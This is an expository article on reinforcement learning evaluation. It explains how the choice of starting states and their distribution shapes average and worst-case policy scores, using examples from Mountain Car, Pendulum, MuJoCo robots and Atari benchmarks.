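# Starting states in reinforcement learning evaluation: average and worst-case performance

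## Starting states and what a policy's score means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a high total reward. Researchers have used it to train game players and robot controllers. To evaluate a trained program, they usually run it many times and report the mean total reward per run. That mean depends on the states in which the runs start. A controller that does very well from 98 of 100 starting states and fails outright from the other two can have a higher mean than one that does fairly well from all 100. Which is better depends on how often those two starting states will come up in use and how much a failure there would matter.

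### The parts of the problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) define it in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

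Mountain Car, a small control task that goes back to Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990, shows all of this on one page. A car sits near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation (the foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks), the state is a pair of numbers, the position $x$ and the velocity $v$. The action $a$ is 0 to push left, 1 to coast or 2 to push right, and each step works out as

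$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

On the steepest part of the hill, gravity pulls the car back two and a half times as hard as the engine pushes it forward, so the car cannot drive straight up and has to roll backwards first to gather speed. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the run ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps.

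One such run is called an episode. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the total reward of an episode, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Mountain Car episodes always stop, so a tester can set $\gamma = 1$. The return is then minus the number of steps, so a car that takes 120 steps to reach the flag has a return of −120.

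The start is the state of the environment when the episode begins. In Mountain Car, the velocity always starts at 0 and the position is uniformly random between −0.6 and −0.4, a range that includes the valley floor at about −0.52. The start set $S_0$ contains all the starts that an evaluation's claims cover. The tester draws starts from a probability distribution over $S_0$, called the starting distribution $\rho$.

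### Average score and worst-case score

The value of a policy from a start $s$ is its expected return from there, averaged over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

A policy therefore has as many values as there are starts, and an evaluation has to boil them down. The usual way is the average score,

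$$J_\rho(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S_0} \rho(s)\, V^\pi(s),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the starts form a continuous range. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, gets the formula in a line by splitting the expected return according to the first state. It is a weighted average, and the weights are the starting probabilities. Nothing about the policy enters the weights. A tester who changes $\rho$ can raise or lower the score of a policy that has not changed at all.

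The worst-case score is the lowest value anywhere in the start set:

$$W(\pi) = \min_{s \in S_0} V^\pi(s).$$

It does not involve $\rho$. It can never exceed the average score, and it equals the average score when $\rho$ puts all its probability on the worst start, so $W$ is also the lowest average that any choice of starting distribution over $S_0$ could produce. (Averages over the worst few per cent of starts lie in between.)

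If the start set contains even one hopeless start, from which no policy can do well, every policy gets a low worst-case score $W$, and the score no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Testers can then look at the shortfall, or regret, which is the best achievable value from a start minus the policy's value from it. A hopeless start has a small shortfall because even the best achievable value is low. Testers who only need a pass mark can set a threshold instead, and the starts from which the policy scores below it make up its failing region.

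### Two policies, two rankings

Suppose starting states are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1. Policy A scores 0.95 from every start except those in one interval of width 0.02, where it scores 0. Policy B scores 0.90 from every start.

These numbers are not far-fetched. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* variant the car earns +100 for reaching the flag and pays 0.1 times the square of its action at each step. Divide the return by 100, and relabel positions −0.6 to −0.4 as 0 to 1. A would then be a thrifty driver that reaches the flag at an action cost of 5, and B a heavier-footed one that spends 10. A's failing interval would be a strip of track 0.004 wide from which it never gets going. (The zero is a round figure: a car that failed while pushing hard would end up below it.)

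On average A wins, since $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$ against 0.90. In the worst case it loses, 0 against 0.90.

The ranking by average score is sensitive to how often starts land in A's failing interval. If this happens with probability $q$, A's average score is $0.95(1-q)$, while B's is 0.90 for any $q$.

| Probability of the failing interval | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
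| 1% | 0.941 | 0.900 |
| 2% (uniform starts) | 0.931 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| 5.3% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 0.900 |

The two policies have the same average score when $q = 1 - 0.90/0.95 = 1/19$, or about 5.3%. Their ranking therefore flips if the bad strip comes up more than about 2.6 times as often in use as in the test. Readers can't tell this from the averages 0.931 and 0.900 alone.

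### Bad starts and bad luck

$W$ measures a policy's performance from its worst start, not in its unluckiest episode. This distinction hardly matters in Mountain Car, where the car's motion is deterministic. If the policy is deterministic too, each start has exactly one return, so repeating a start gives the tester no new information. The only randomness is then in how the start is drawn.

In most tasks, chance also affects what happens after the start, for example through a gust of wind or an opponent's move. Suppose that from every start, policy C gets a return of 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02. Its value is then 0.931 from every start, so its average and worst-case scores are both 0.931. If we draw starts at random, run one episode of A and one of C from each, and record only the returns, both policies' returns follow the same distribution, with 98% at 0.95 and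 2% at 0. We cannot distinguish the policies from any amount of such data, although A's worst-case score is 0 and C's is 0.931.

The law of total variance puts this in a formula. Writing $G$ for the return of an episode,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{s\sim\rho}\big(V^\pi(s)\big).$$

The first term measures variation from luck during the episode, and the second measures variation between starts. A and C have the same total, about 0.018, but A's comes entirely from the second term and C's entirely from the first. An evaluator can tell them apart by recording the starts and running repeat episodes from the same start. If A scores zero once, it is certain to score zero again from that start, while C has only a one-in-fifty chance of repeating the zero.

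### When one policy is best from every start

In a finite problem, A and B can be combined into a policy whose value from every state is at least as high as the better of the two. At each state, the new policy takes A's action if A has the higher value from that state, and B's action otherwise. In the example, its value is 0.95 outside the strip and 0.90 inside it, so its average is 0.949 and its worst case is 0.90.

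With finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and no limit on which policies are allowed, this kind of combining can produce a policy that has the highest possible value from every state. Grand-Clément calls a policy optimal if it has the highest average score for one given $\rho$, and uniformly optimal if it has the highest average score for every $\rho$. Uniform optimality is equivalent to having the highest possible value from every state, because for each state there is a $\rho$ that always starts there. In this setting, there is always a uniformly optimal policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. Agarwal and colleagues credit the result to Bellman and Dreyfus in 1959.

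It works because the best values $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. There is a separate maximisation for each state. Picking the best action in one state never gets in the way of picking the best action in another, so there is no trade-off between starts for $\rho$ to settle.

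A tester, or a training algorithm, works with one particular $\rho$ all the same. Suppose $\rho$ has full support, which in a finite problem means that it gives every state some positive probability. The gap between the best possible average score and the policy's own is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\big),$$

the mean shortfall. No term can be negative. If the policy is optimal for this $\rho$, the sum is zero, so every term is zero, and since every weight is positive the shortfall is zero from every state. Optimal under one full-support distribution therefore means optimal under all of them. (On a continuous range of starts each single point has probability zero, and the argument needs an extra assumption about how smoothly values vary.)

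Without full support the conclusion fails, as a small example from Grand-Clément shows. Every episode starts in state $s_0$, where one action leads to a safe state with a reward of 1/2 per step forever. The other leads to $s_1$, where the policy must choose again. The good action at $s_1$ leads with probability 3/4 to a state with a reward of +1 per step, and otherwise to a state with a reward of −1 per step. The bad action reverses those odds. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the safe route has a value of 1/2 from $s_0$, and the route through $s_1$ has at most 1/4. Any policy that takes the safe route is therefore optimal from $s_0$, even if it would choose the bad action at $s_1$. Its score from $s_0$ doesn't depend on that choice, but if it started at $s_1$, its value would be −1/2, when +1/2 was available.

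Such hidden mistakes can also show up when the starting state stays the same. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, two optimal policies reach the same good end state by different routes, and each would make a mistake on the route it never takes. A policy that chooses between their actions with equal probability in every state ends up in the bad state half the time.

A policy that is optimal from a start state is also optimal from every state it can reach from there. When the start set $S_0$ is only part of the state space, the guarantee therefore extends to any state the policy can reach from $S_0$, but states outside $S_0$ that it never reaches remain unchecked.

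The full-support argument also requires exact optimality, which trained policies seldom achieve. If the mean shortfall is $\delta$, the shortfall from a particular state $s$ can be as large as $\delta/\rho(s)$, which is enormous when $\rho(s)$ is tiny. Suppose the best achievable score were 0.95 from every start. A's mean shortfall would be 0.019, which looks nearly perfect, but its shortfall inside the strip, which contains 2% of starts, would be $0.019/0.02 = 0.95$, meaning it scores 0 there.

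Agarwal and colleagues find a similar ratio when they analyse training. They divide the share of time an optimal policy spends in each state by the probability of starting there, and some of their bounds on how long gradient ascent takes grow with the square of the largest such ratio. They prove that methods of this kind cannot avoid some dependence on the ratio, although a refinement called the natural policy gradient does avoid it in the finite case. Giving every state a small probability of being the start is enough in principle, but training can then be very slow.

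### When no allowed policy is best everywhere

All of this assumes that a policy can choose its action in each state separately. A policy that cannot tell two states apart cannot do this. A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states may not be able to either, because adjusting its parameters to improve its behaviour in one state also changes its behaviour in others.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give about the simplest case there could be. Two states look identical to the agent. In one of them action A is right and in the other action B is right, with payoffs of plus and minus 100. No setting of the policy is best for both. To see what the starting distribution does here, strip the example down to a single payoff, let episodes begin in the first state with probability $q$ and in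 the second otherwise, and let the policy play action A with probability $x$. Its average score is

$$100\,(2x-1)(2q-1).$$

If $q$ is above one half, the policy with the best average score is $x = 1$, which scores +100 from the first state and −100 from the second. If $q$ is below one half, the best choice is $x = 0$ and the scores swap. A shift in $q$ from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore reverses the policy, and in both cases it scores −100 from the less common start. The best worst-case score comes from a coin flip, $x = 1/2$, which scores 0 from both states. Optimizing the average and optimizing the worst case therefore lead to different policies here, and more training would not change that.

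Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that comparing policies state by state generally gives only a partial order, because one policy can be better from some states and worse from others. When every policy is available, at least one does as well as or better than all the others from every state. When only a restricted class is available, usually none does, and "the best policy" has no meaning until someone chooses how much weight to give each state. If A and B were the only two policies available, A would score higher under uniform starts despite doing poorly from 2% of them, and B would score higher under any distribution with more than 5.3% of starts on the strip.

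Both situations appear in Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*. They study an attacker that crosses a grid using a coarse map, which forces it to use the same action probabilities in every cell of a region. Without that restriction, the starting distribution has no effect on the optimal policy, provided every cell has positive probability. Under the restriction, each region gets a single compromise action, chosen for its average performance over the region's cells. The average weights each cell by the discounted time the attacker spends there, which depends on where the attacker starts. To find the best value from a particular cell, Guan and colleagues solve the whole problem again with all the starting probability on that cell. A tester can similarly train a policy of the same kind from one suspect start alone. If it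 does well there, good performance from that start was possible, and the original failure came from a compromise or from unfinished training.

Limits on expected totals can make the best policy depend on where episodes start, just as limits on what a policy can represent can. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) contains a two-state example. Leaving the first state earns a reward but reduces a second total, whose expected value over all starts must not fall below zero. The second state adds to that total at every step, whatever the policy does. Episodes that start there help offset the reductions in the others, so the best probability of leaving the first state depends on how often episodes start in each state.

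It is less clear how much this matters for large neural networks. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots partly from states that the robots had already visited, and worried that the extra starts would bias the policy away from the original task. They think this bias is often small if the network is large enough for the problem, and that it also helps if the new starts include all the old ones. They add that nobody can guarantee the network is large enough. They scored every policy on the original starts, which seems the right precaution, because a network that could in principle do well everywhere may still, after a finite amount of training, have learned least about the starts it trained on least.

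*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that in tasks that never end, if each policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, its long-run reward per step is the same from every start and so does not depend on $\rho$. Naik and colleagues recommend this measure for continuing tasks, partly because the agent may never see its starting states again. The measure does not work for Mountain Car, where each episode ends at the flag and the next begins at a newly drawn position on the valley floor.

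## Choosing the range and distribution of starting states

Many testers use whatever states the benchmark's reset function produces, without choosing a start set or a starting distribution. Those who do choose should settle the start set before the probabilities, because it is easy to confuse how likely a start is with whether it belongs in the test. The steps, in order, are to list the variables that define a start, bound each one, remove impossible combinations, decide how to handle starts that normal operation never produces, and choose a distribution over the remaining starts.

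### Listing the variables

A starting state must specify everything the simulator needs to continue from it. These variables are seldom the same as the observation, the numbers the policy receives as input. In Pendulum, for example, a motor has to swing a rod up and hold it upright. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documentation gives the observation as $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and the angular velocity, where the angle $\theta$ is 0 when the rod is upright. The state has only two numbers, $\theta$ and the angular velocity, because $\theta$ determines both its cosine and its sine. A tester who drew all three observation numbers independently would nearly always get a start that matches no position of the rod, because the squares of the sine and cosine must add up to 1.

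The gap between the size of the observation and the number of values that define the starting state grows as robots become more complex. The simulated walker in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation has an observation of 348 numbers, but only 24 position numbers and 23 velocities define its start. Most of the other numbers in the observation are quantities such as inertias and forces, which the simulator computes.

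An observation can also leave out part of the simulator's state. The one-legged robot in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation does not observe how far along the track it is. That probably doesn't matter on flat ground, but other omissions do. The version history in the Farama Foundation's *Reach* documentation, which covers a robot arm that has to move its gripper to a target, lists a fix for a reset that did not properly restore the simulator's internal state. Before that fix, something from one episode could carry over into the next, and a tester looking only at the documented variables would not have known.

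In the Reach task, the gripper always starts in the same place, but the target's starting position varies by up to 0.15 metres along each axis. Someone who listed only the robot's joints as start variables would wrongly conclude that the task has a single starting state. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) guards against this mistake by dividing every state into one part for the agent's own body and one for its surroundings, which is a good habit when listing start variables.

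### Bounding them

Some bounds on starting states can be taken from the task itself. To start simulated walking robots from a wider range of states, *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) took each joint's lower and upper limits from the files that describe the robots.

The observation ranges in a task's documentation are a worse source. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the observed position can range from −4.8 to 4.8 and the pole's angle from −24° to 24°. But the episode ends when the position passes ±2.4 or the angle passes ±12°. If a tester drew both uniformly from the observation ranges, three quarters of the starts would already be outside these limits.

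Ranges for velocities are harder to choose. In Cart Pole, the observation range for both the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity is minus infinity to infinity, so the tester has to pick a bound. One reasonable way is to record the velocities that occur in ordinary runs and set the bound somewhat beyond the largest. No single bound is right, so readers need to know which one the tester chose.

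### Removing impossible and finished starts

The ranges of all the variables together form a box, and some states in the box may be impossible. In Mountain Car, the track ends in a wall at position −1.2, and the car's velocity becomes 0 when it hits the wall. The box includes states where the car is at −1.2 and moving left, which can never occur. Legged robots have many more impossible states. For example, if a tester bends Hopper's joints at random and leaves the torso at its usual height, the foot can end up under the floor.

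The tester then has to replace the bad draws, and how they do so affects the distribution. Suppose the tester draws Hopper's torso angle uniformly from −0.3 to 0.3 radians and wants to keep it within ±0.2. Redrawing until the angle fits gives a uniform distribution over ±0.2. Moving each bad angle to the nearest limit puts a third of all starts at exactly −0.2 or 0.2.

Those starts would be useless anyway, because Hopper counts as having fallen when its torso angle reaches 0.2 radians or its height drops to 0.7. The default starts are far from these limits, with noise of only ±0.005 on each variable. Raising the reset noise scale, which controls the noise on all the variables, to 0.4 would put the torso angle outside the limits in about half of the starts, and those episodes would end almost at once under any policy. The same problem would arise with the pendulum in the Farama Foundation's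 *Inverted Pendulum* documentation, which also gives a limit of 0.2 radians and has a default noise scale of 0.01. Extra noise would not end episodes early for the two-legged runner in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, because they always last the full 1,000 steps.

The noise scale also applies the same number to metres, radians, and both linear and angular velocities. An error of 0.1 metres in height and an error of 0.1 radians per second in angular velocity are not equally serious for a hopping robot. Setting a separate range for each variable takes more work, but each range then has a physical meaning.

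A starting state that can occur is part of the task, even if no policy can succeed from it. The tester should not remove it without saying so just because the policy did badly from it.

### Starts that normal operation never produces

Some possible states never occur in an ordinary run. Suppose the car in Mountain Car is at position 0.49 and moving left at its top speed of 0.07. Each new position is the old one plus the new velocity, so the car must have been at 0.56 one step earlier. But the episode ends when the car reaches 0.5, so no sequence of actions from any ordinary start leads to this state, even though the physics allows it and a person could push a real car into it.

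Whether to include such starts depends on what the test is for. Wang and Liu leave them out. They study changes to the agent's surroundings before an episode begins, and require that the changed state be reachable from the standard one. Their test task is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. The standard kitchen has empty counters, and the allowed changes are to put an onion or a dish on a counter, or to put onions in an empty pot. The distance between two kitchens is the smallest number of such changes that turns one into the other, and the tester sets a maximum distance.

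Their reason is that a saboteur or a careless colleague could really make these changes, whereas nobody could carry out an attack that required putting an arbitrary set of numbers in the simulator's memory. A failure after one of these changes is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test.

There is also a good argument for testing from states that are unreachable in the model, because models leave things out and these states may still occur in practice. For example, a cleaner who moves a warehouse robot between shifts may leave it in a state that no sequence of its own actions could produce. Ordinary testing gives the least information about these starts, because even a policy that is optimal from the usual starts can perform badly in states it never reaches from them.

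It seems best to keep two sets of starting states and report a score for each. The reachable set supports claims about normal operation, and the wider set supports claims about recovery after interference from outside the model. If the tester pools them, a low score could mean either that the policy performs poorly in normal operation or that it recovers poorly from interference.

Testers can easily collect reachable starting states by running a policy from the standard start for a random number of steps and saving the state it ends in. These states will be skewed towards the ones that policy happens to visit, so using a few different policies, including a weak one, is better than using only one.

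### Four distributions and the claims they support

The tester can now attach probabilities. The four usual choices support different claims.

| Distribution | What a good average supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deployment | The policy will do about this well in use | Whether future starts will resemble the forecast |
| Benchmark default | The policy beats earlier ones on the same version of the task | Performance from any other starts |
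| Uniform over the start set | The policy does well over most of the range, measured in the stated coordinates | How often each part of the range comes up in use |
| Deliberately broad | The policy does well on average from unusual starts too | Average performance in use |

The distribution of starting states expected in deployment is the obvious choice for someone deciding whether to use a policy. Estimating it requires data, usually a log of starts from the real system or from the system the policy will replace. Logs are least reliable for rare starts. If a policy fails from 2% of real starts, a log of 50 starts has about a 36% chance of containing none of them, and in that case a tester who replays the log will see no failures.

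A benchmark's default distribution of starting states is a convention, useful because research groups that share it can compare their averages. Those averages are not necessarily estimates of performance in deployment, since the reset function may not have been designed to imitate any particular deployment.

By design, a broad distribution gives unusual starts more weight than they would have in use. Reda and colleagues control the breadth with a single number $\kappa$. They draw each joint's angle uniformly from $\kappa\theta_{\min}$ to $\kappa\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\min}$ and $\theta_{\max}$ are the joint's limits. At $\kappa = 0$ every joint starts at zero, and at $\kappa = 1$ each can start anywhere within its limits. Plotting the score against $\kappa$ is more informative than taking one average at an arbitrary width, because the tester can see where the score starts to drop.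 It dropped for most of the policies that Reda and colleagues had trained only at $\kappa = 0$.

Broad distributions can also miss ordinary starting states when there are many variables. Hopper's starting state has six positions and six velocities. If each is drawn independently and uniformly from a wide range, the chance that all 12 fall in the middle half of their ranges is $(1/2)^{12}$, or one in 4,096. A test with a thousand broad starts might therefore include none that resemble a robot standing normally. Drawing some starts from the default distribution and some from the broad one, and reporting the two averages separately, solves this problem.

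### "Uniform" depends on the coordinates

A distribution that is uniform in one variable is usually not uniform in another that describes the same starting states equally well. A uniform distribution is therefore not neutral, though people often choose it because it seems to be.

Pendulum shows this with one line of trigonometry. The documented starts are uniform in the angle $\theta$, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. But a tester could just as well describe a start by the height of the rod's free end. With a rod of length 1, the height above the pivot is $h = \cos\theta$, which runs from −1 when the rod hangs down to 1 when it is upright. (Each height between the two occurs once on the left and once on the right, so the tester would flip a coin for the side.) If the angle is uniform, the probability density of the height is

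$$p(h) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{1-h^2}},$$

which is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards both ends. Near the top and bottom of the circle the rod's end moves mostly sideways, so a wide range of angles fits into a narrow range of heights. A distribution that is uniform in height has a density of 1/2 everywhere.

| Starting position of the rod | Uniform in angle | Uniform in height |
|---|---|---|
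| Within 30° of upright | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Within 30° of horizontal | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Within 30° of hanging straight down | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Everywhere else | 33.3% | 36.6% |

Suppose that policy D scores 1 from every start except those within 30° of hanging straight down, where it scores 0, and that policy E scores 0.9 from every start. D averages 0.833 when starting angles are drawn uniformly, which is worse than E, but 0.933 when starting heights are drawn uniformly, which is better. The description "we drew starts uniformly from all positions of the pendulum" would be true of both methods.

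In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the Farama Foundation specifies that the target is distributed uniformly within a disk. A reimplementation that drew the target's direction and distance from the centre uniformly would instead put half the targets in the inner quarter of the disk's area.

No choice of coordinates is inherently correct. The tester can only state which coordinates were used, and perhaps recompute the average in a second set to see whether the ranking changes. The worst-case score doesn't depend on the coordinates because it doesn't weight the starting states, so D's is 0 in any of them. The average over a log of real starts is also the same however the tester writes the starts down.

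### What current benchmarks do

The table shows default starting states from the Farama Foundation's documentation of Gymnasium, except those for Reach, which come from its documentation of a companion library of robot tasks. For comparison, the last column gives the simulator's limits or the points at which the episode ends.

| Task | Default start | Relevant limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle from −π to π, angular velocity from −1 to 1 | Angular velocity up to ±8 |
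| Cart Pole | All four variables within ±0.05 | Ends beyond ±2.4 in position or ±0.2095 radians in angle |
| Mountain Car | Position from −0.6 to −0.4, velocity 0 | Track from −1.2 to the flag at 0.5 |
| Hopper | Standing at height 1.25, all variables ±0.005 | Ends at a height of 0.7 or a torso angle of ±0.2 |
| Half Cheetah | Positions ±0.1, velocities normal with standard deviation 0.1 | Never ends early |
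| Humanoid | Standing at height 1.4, all variables ±0.01 | Ends below a height of 1.0 or above 2.0 |
| Reach | Gripper fixed, target within ±0.15 metres on each axis | Never ends early |

Most of these ranges are tiny. Hopper's torso starts tilted by at most 2.5% of the angle that would end the episode, and Cart Pole's cart starts off-center by at most about 2% of the distance to the edge. Mountain Car's starts cover 12% of the track and only one velocity. Pendulum is the exception because it can start at any angle, though its starts cover only an eighth of the velocity range. Reda and colleagues call the usual starts of walking benchmarks "nearly deterministic". They used a different simulator, PyBullet, whose default range of ±0.1 for each joint angle is wider than Hopper's.

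MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, also a hopping task, instead randomizes the joint angles within their allowed ranges. The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, does much the same in its hopper and walker tasks, drawing the angle of each limited joint uniformly between its limits. "Hopper" results from different libraries may therefore describe a robot that starts upright or one that starts collapsed. Pendulum's starting states also vary between libraries. In RLForge, a smaller library, the rod always starts at rest, hanging straight down, so the evaluation would never reveal that a policy can't recover from an awkward spinning start.

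Documentation can also be wrong about starting states. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview, all the Gymnasium tasks that use the MuJoCo physics simulator add Gaussian noise to a fixed starting state. But according to the pages for the individual tasks, the noise is uniform in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Half Cheetah only the velocity noise is Gaussian.

A code example in the Pendulum documentation requests starts between −0.7 and 0.5, but the printed result is a rod at about 1.15 radians with an angular velocity of −0.89, both outside that range. The Mountain Car example requests a start value of $\pi/2$, which would be off the end of the track, and gets an ordinary start at −0.46. It looks as if somebody swapped the option names between the two pages and the software ignored the ones it did not recognize. A tester who copied either example would believe they had widened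 the range of starts and would report a test they had not run. In Reach, the starts did not match the documentation until a later version fixed them.

It helps to save each start as the simulator produced it and to check the saved values against the intended range before looking at any scores. Recording the task version, simulator version and random seed also helps, because MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions.

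### Atari and the memorized game

Researchers have debated starting states longest in Atari games. They run these games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which the Farama Foundation now maintains. The original games are deterministic, so if a game always starts from the same state, the same button presses always lead to the same score. The foundation warns in its ALE documentation, *Environments*, that an agent can match the best known results by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. A thousand test episodes of such an agent would all give the same score.

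Testers at first varied the start only a little. With random no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of frames, usually up to 30, before it takes control. This gives only about thirty possible starts, all within the first half-second of the game. Because nothing after the start is random, an agent could in principle memorize a sequence of actions for each one.

In some games, random no-ops give fewer than thirty different starting states. The Farama Foundation lists eight games, including Breakout and Tennis, that stay frozen until the player presses a button. Waiting before the press doesn't change the screen, so if the press comes after the random wait, the agent may see the same start every time. The *Atari* documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many games at once, still includes options for both random no-ops and an automatic press of the fire button after each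 reset.

Nair and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in 2015. They started the agent from points in a skilled human's games, which it might never have reached on its own. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used both protocols on 49 games in their paper on Double DQN, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN), then the standard Atari agent. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the original DQN's median score was about 93% with no-op starts and about 47% with human starts. The human-start episodes also ran for up to 30 minutes instead of 5, and the DQN figures came from separately trained agents, so the starts may not account for the whole drop, but it still makes sense to report both scores.

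With sticky actions, the game has a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. Suppose a memorized sequence contains 20 actions, each different from the one before. The chance that all of them take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Once an action is delayed, the memorized sequence no longer fits the state of the game, and the agent has to choose its actions based on what is on the screen.

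The official ALE documentation, Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, now strongly encourages researchers to keep the default repeat probability of 0.25 and to report it. This is the highest value at which human play-testers could not feel any lag in the controls. The stated aim is to separate research on finding one good sequence of actions from research on controllers that can cope with disturbances.

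Environments whose names end in v5 use a sticky-action probability of 25%, while the older v4 environments, which are still available, use 0%. The foundation warns that sticky actions can lower scores, so v4 and v5 results are not comparable without an adjustment.

Sticky actions add randomness during the episode, but every episode can still begin in the same state. The set of starting states then has only one member, so the average and worst-case scores over that set are equal. An evaluator who wants to know how an Atari agent copes with different starting positions still needs something like human starts, and can use sticky actions as well.

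Each game also has modes and difficulty levels, with 24 combinations in Breakout. These settings can change the game's rules as well as its starting position, so it makes more sense to report them as part of the task than to mix them into the starting distribution.

### What to report

A report should include everything a reader needs to reproduce the test. The right-hand column gives example entries for an imaginary test of a deterministic policy on Pendulum.

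| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Task, library and simulator versions, changed settings | Pendulum-v1, Gymnasium version number, gravity left at 10 |
| Variables that define a start | Angle (0 is upright) and angular velocity |
| Range of each variable, and the reason for it | −π to π, the full circle; −8 to 8, the simulator's limit |
| Starts removed, and the method | None; every combination is possible and no episode ends early |
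| Starts outside normal operation | Not checked for reachability; separate score for velocities beyond ±1 |
| Distribution, with its coordinates | Uniform in angle and in angular velocity, drawn independently |
| Claim that the distribution is meant to support | Good performance across the range, not a forecast of use |
| Chance after the start | None |
| Number of starts, and episodes per start | 1,000 starts, one episode each |
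| Starts used in training | Gymnasium default, velocities within ±1 |
| Evidence of the starts actually used | File with all 1,000 starts, their returns and the random seed |

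## Testing a policy from starts it was not trained on

Benchmarks usually use the same narrow range of starting states for training and testing. A policy for a walking robot could therefore score well either because it has learned to walk from most positions or because it has learned one sequence of movements that only works from the usual position. Testers can find out which by starting the robot in other positions.

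A policy may score low from the new starts because it generalizes poorly or because those starts are harder. A robot that begins on its back will usually earn less reward than one that begins on its feet, however good its policy. To distinguish the two explanations, the tester needs to compare the policy with a second one that was trained on the new starts as well.

### The widening test

The test begins with a policy $\pi_0$ trained on starts from a narrow distribution $\rho_0$. The tester widens the distribution in steps, written $\rho_\kappa$ for growing values of a width $\kappa$. At each step the tester trains another policy, $\pi_\kappa$, on the wider starts, with the same algorithm, network and amount of training. Both policies then run from the same starts, drawn from $\rho_\kappa$. The fall in $\pi_0$'s average score has two parts:

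$$J_{\rho_0}(\pi_0) - J_{\rho_\kappa}(\pi_0) = \underbrace{J_{\rho_0}(\pi_0) - J_{\rho_\kappa}(\pi_\kappa)}_{\text{harder task}} + \underbrace{J_{\rho_\kappa}(\pi_\kappa) - J_{\rho_\kappa}(\pi_0)}_{\text{failure to generalize}}.$$

If $\pi_\kappa$ does nearly as well on the wide starts as $\pi_0$ did on the narrow ones, the wide starts make the task barely harder, so nearly all of the drop in $\pi_0$'s performance is a failure to generalize.

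Training may not make $\pi_\kappa$ the best policy for the wide starts, so the best achievable average over $\rho_\kappa$ may be higher than $\pi_\kappa$'s. The second term is therefore a lower bound on $\pi_0$'s mean shortfall over $\rho_\kappa$. If $\pi_\kappa$ is badly trained, the split overstates how hard the task is and understates that shortfall.

Widening the range also keeps the old starts in the test, and they raise the average. Suppose a policy averages 0.90 over a range of one variable, and 0.80 after the tester makes the range 25% wider. Four fifths of the starts in the wider range are old ones, which still average 0.90, so the new ones average $(0.80 - 0.8 \times 0.90)/0.2 = 0.40$. The effect is weaker when many variables are widened, because few starts then fall inside the old range on every variable. A tester can avoid the effect by scoring the new starts separately, or by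 shifting the range until it no longer overlaps the old one.

### Walking robots

Reda and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on four simulated walking robots, with $\kappa$ as the fraction of each joint's range from which they drew its starting angle. They trained the policies with TD3, an algorithm that trains a network to choose actions alongside networks that estimate the return those actions will bring. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and averaged the results. These are their figures for Walker2D, a two-legged robot:

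| $\kappa$ in the test | Policy trained at that $\kappa$ | Policy trained at $\kappa = 0$ | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,459.3 | 2,459.3 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2,358.8 | 644.0 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1,792.5 | 199.1 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 1,497.1 | 131.5 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 1,255.7 | 60.6 | 5% |
| 1 | 584.9 | 9.8 | 2% |

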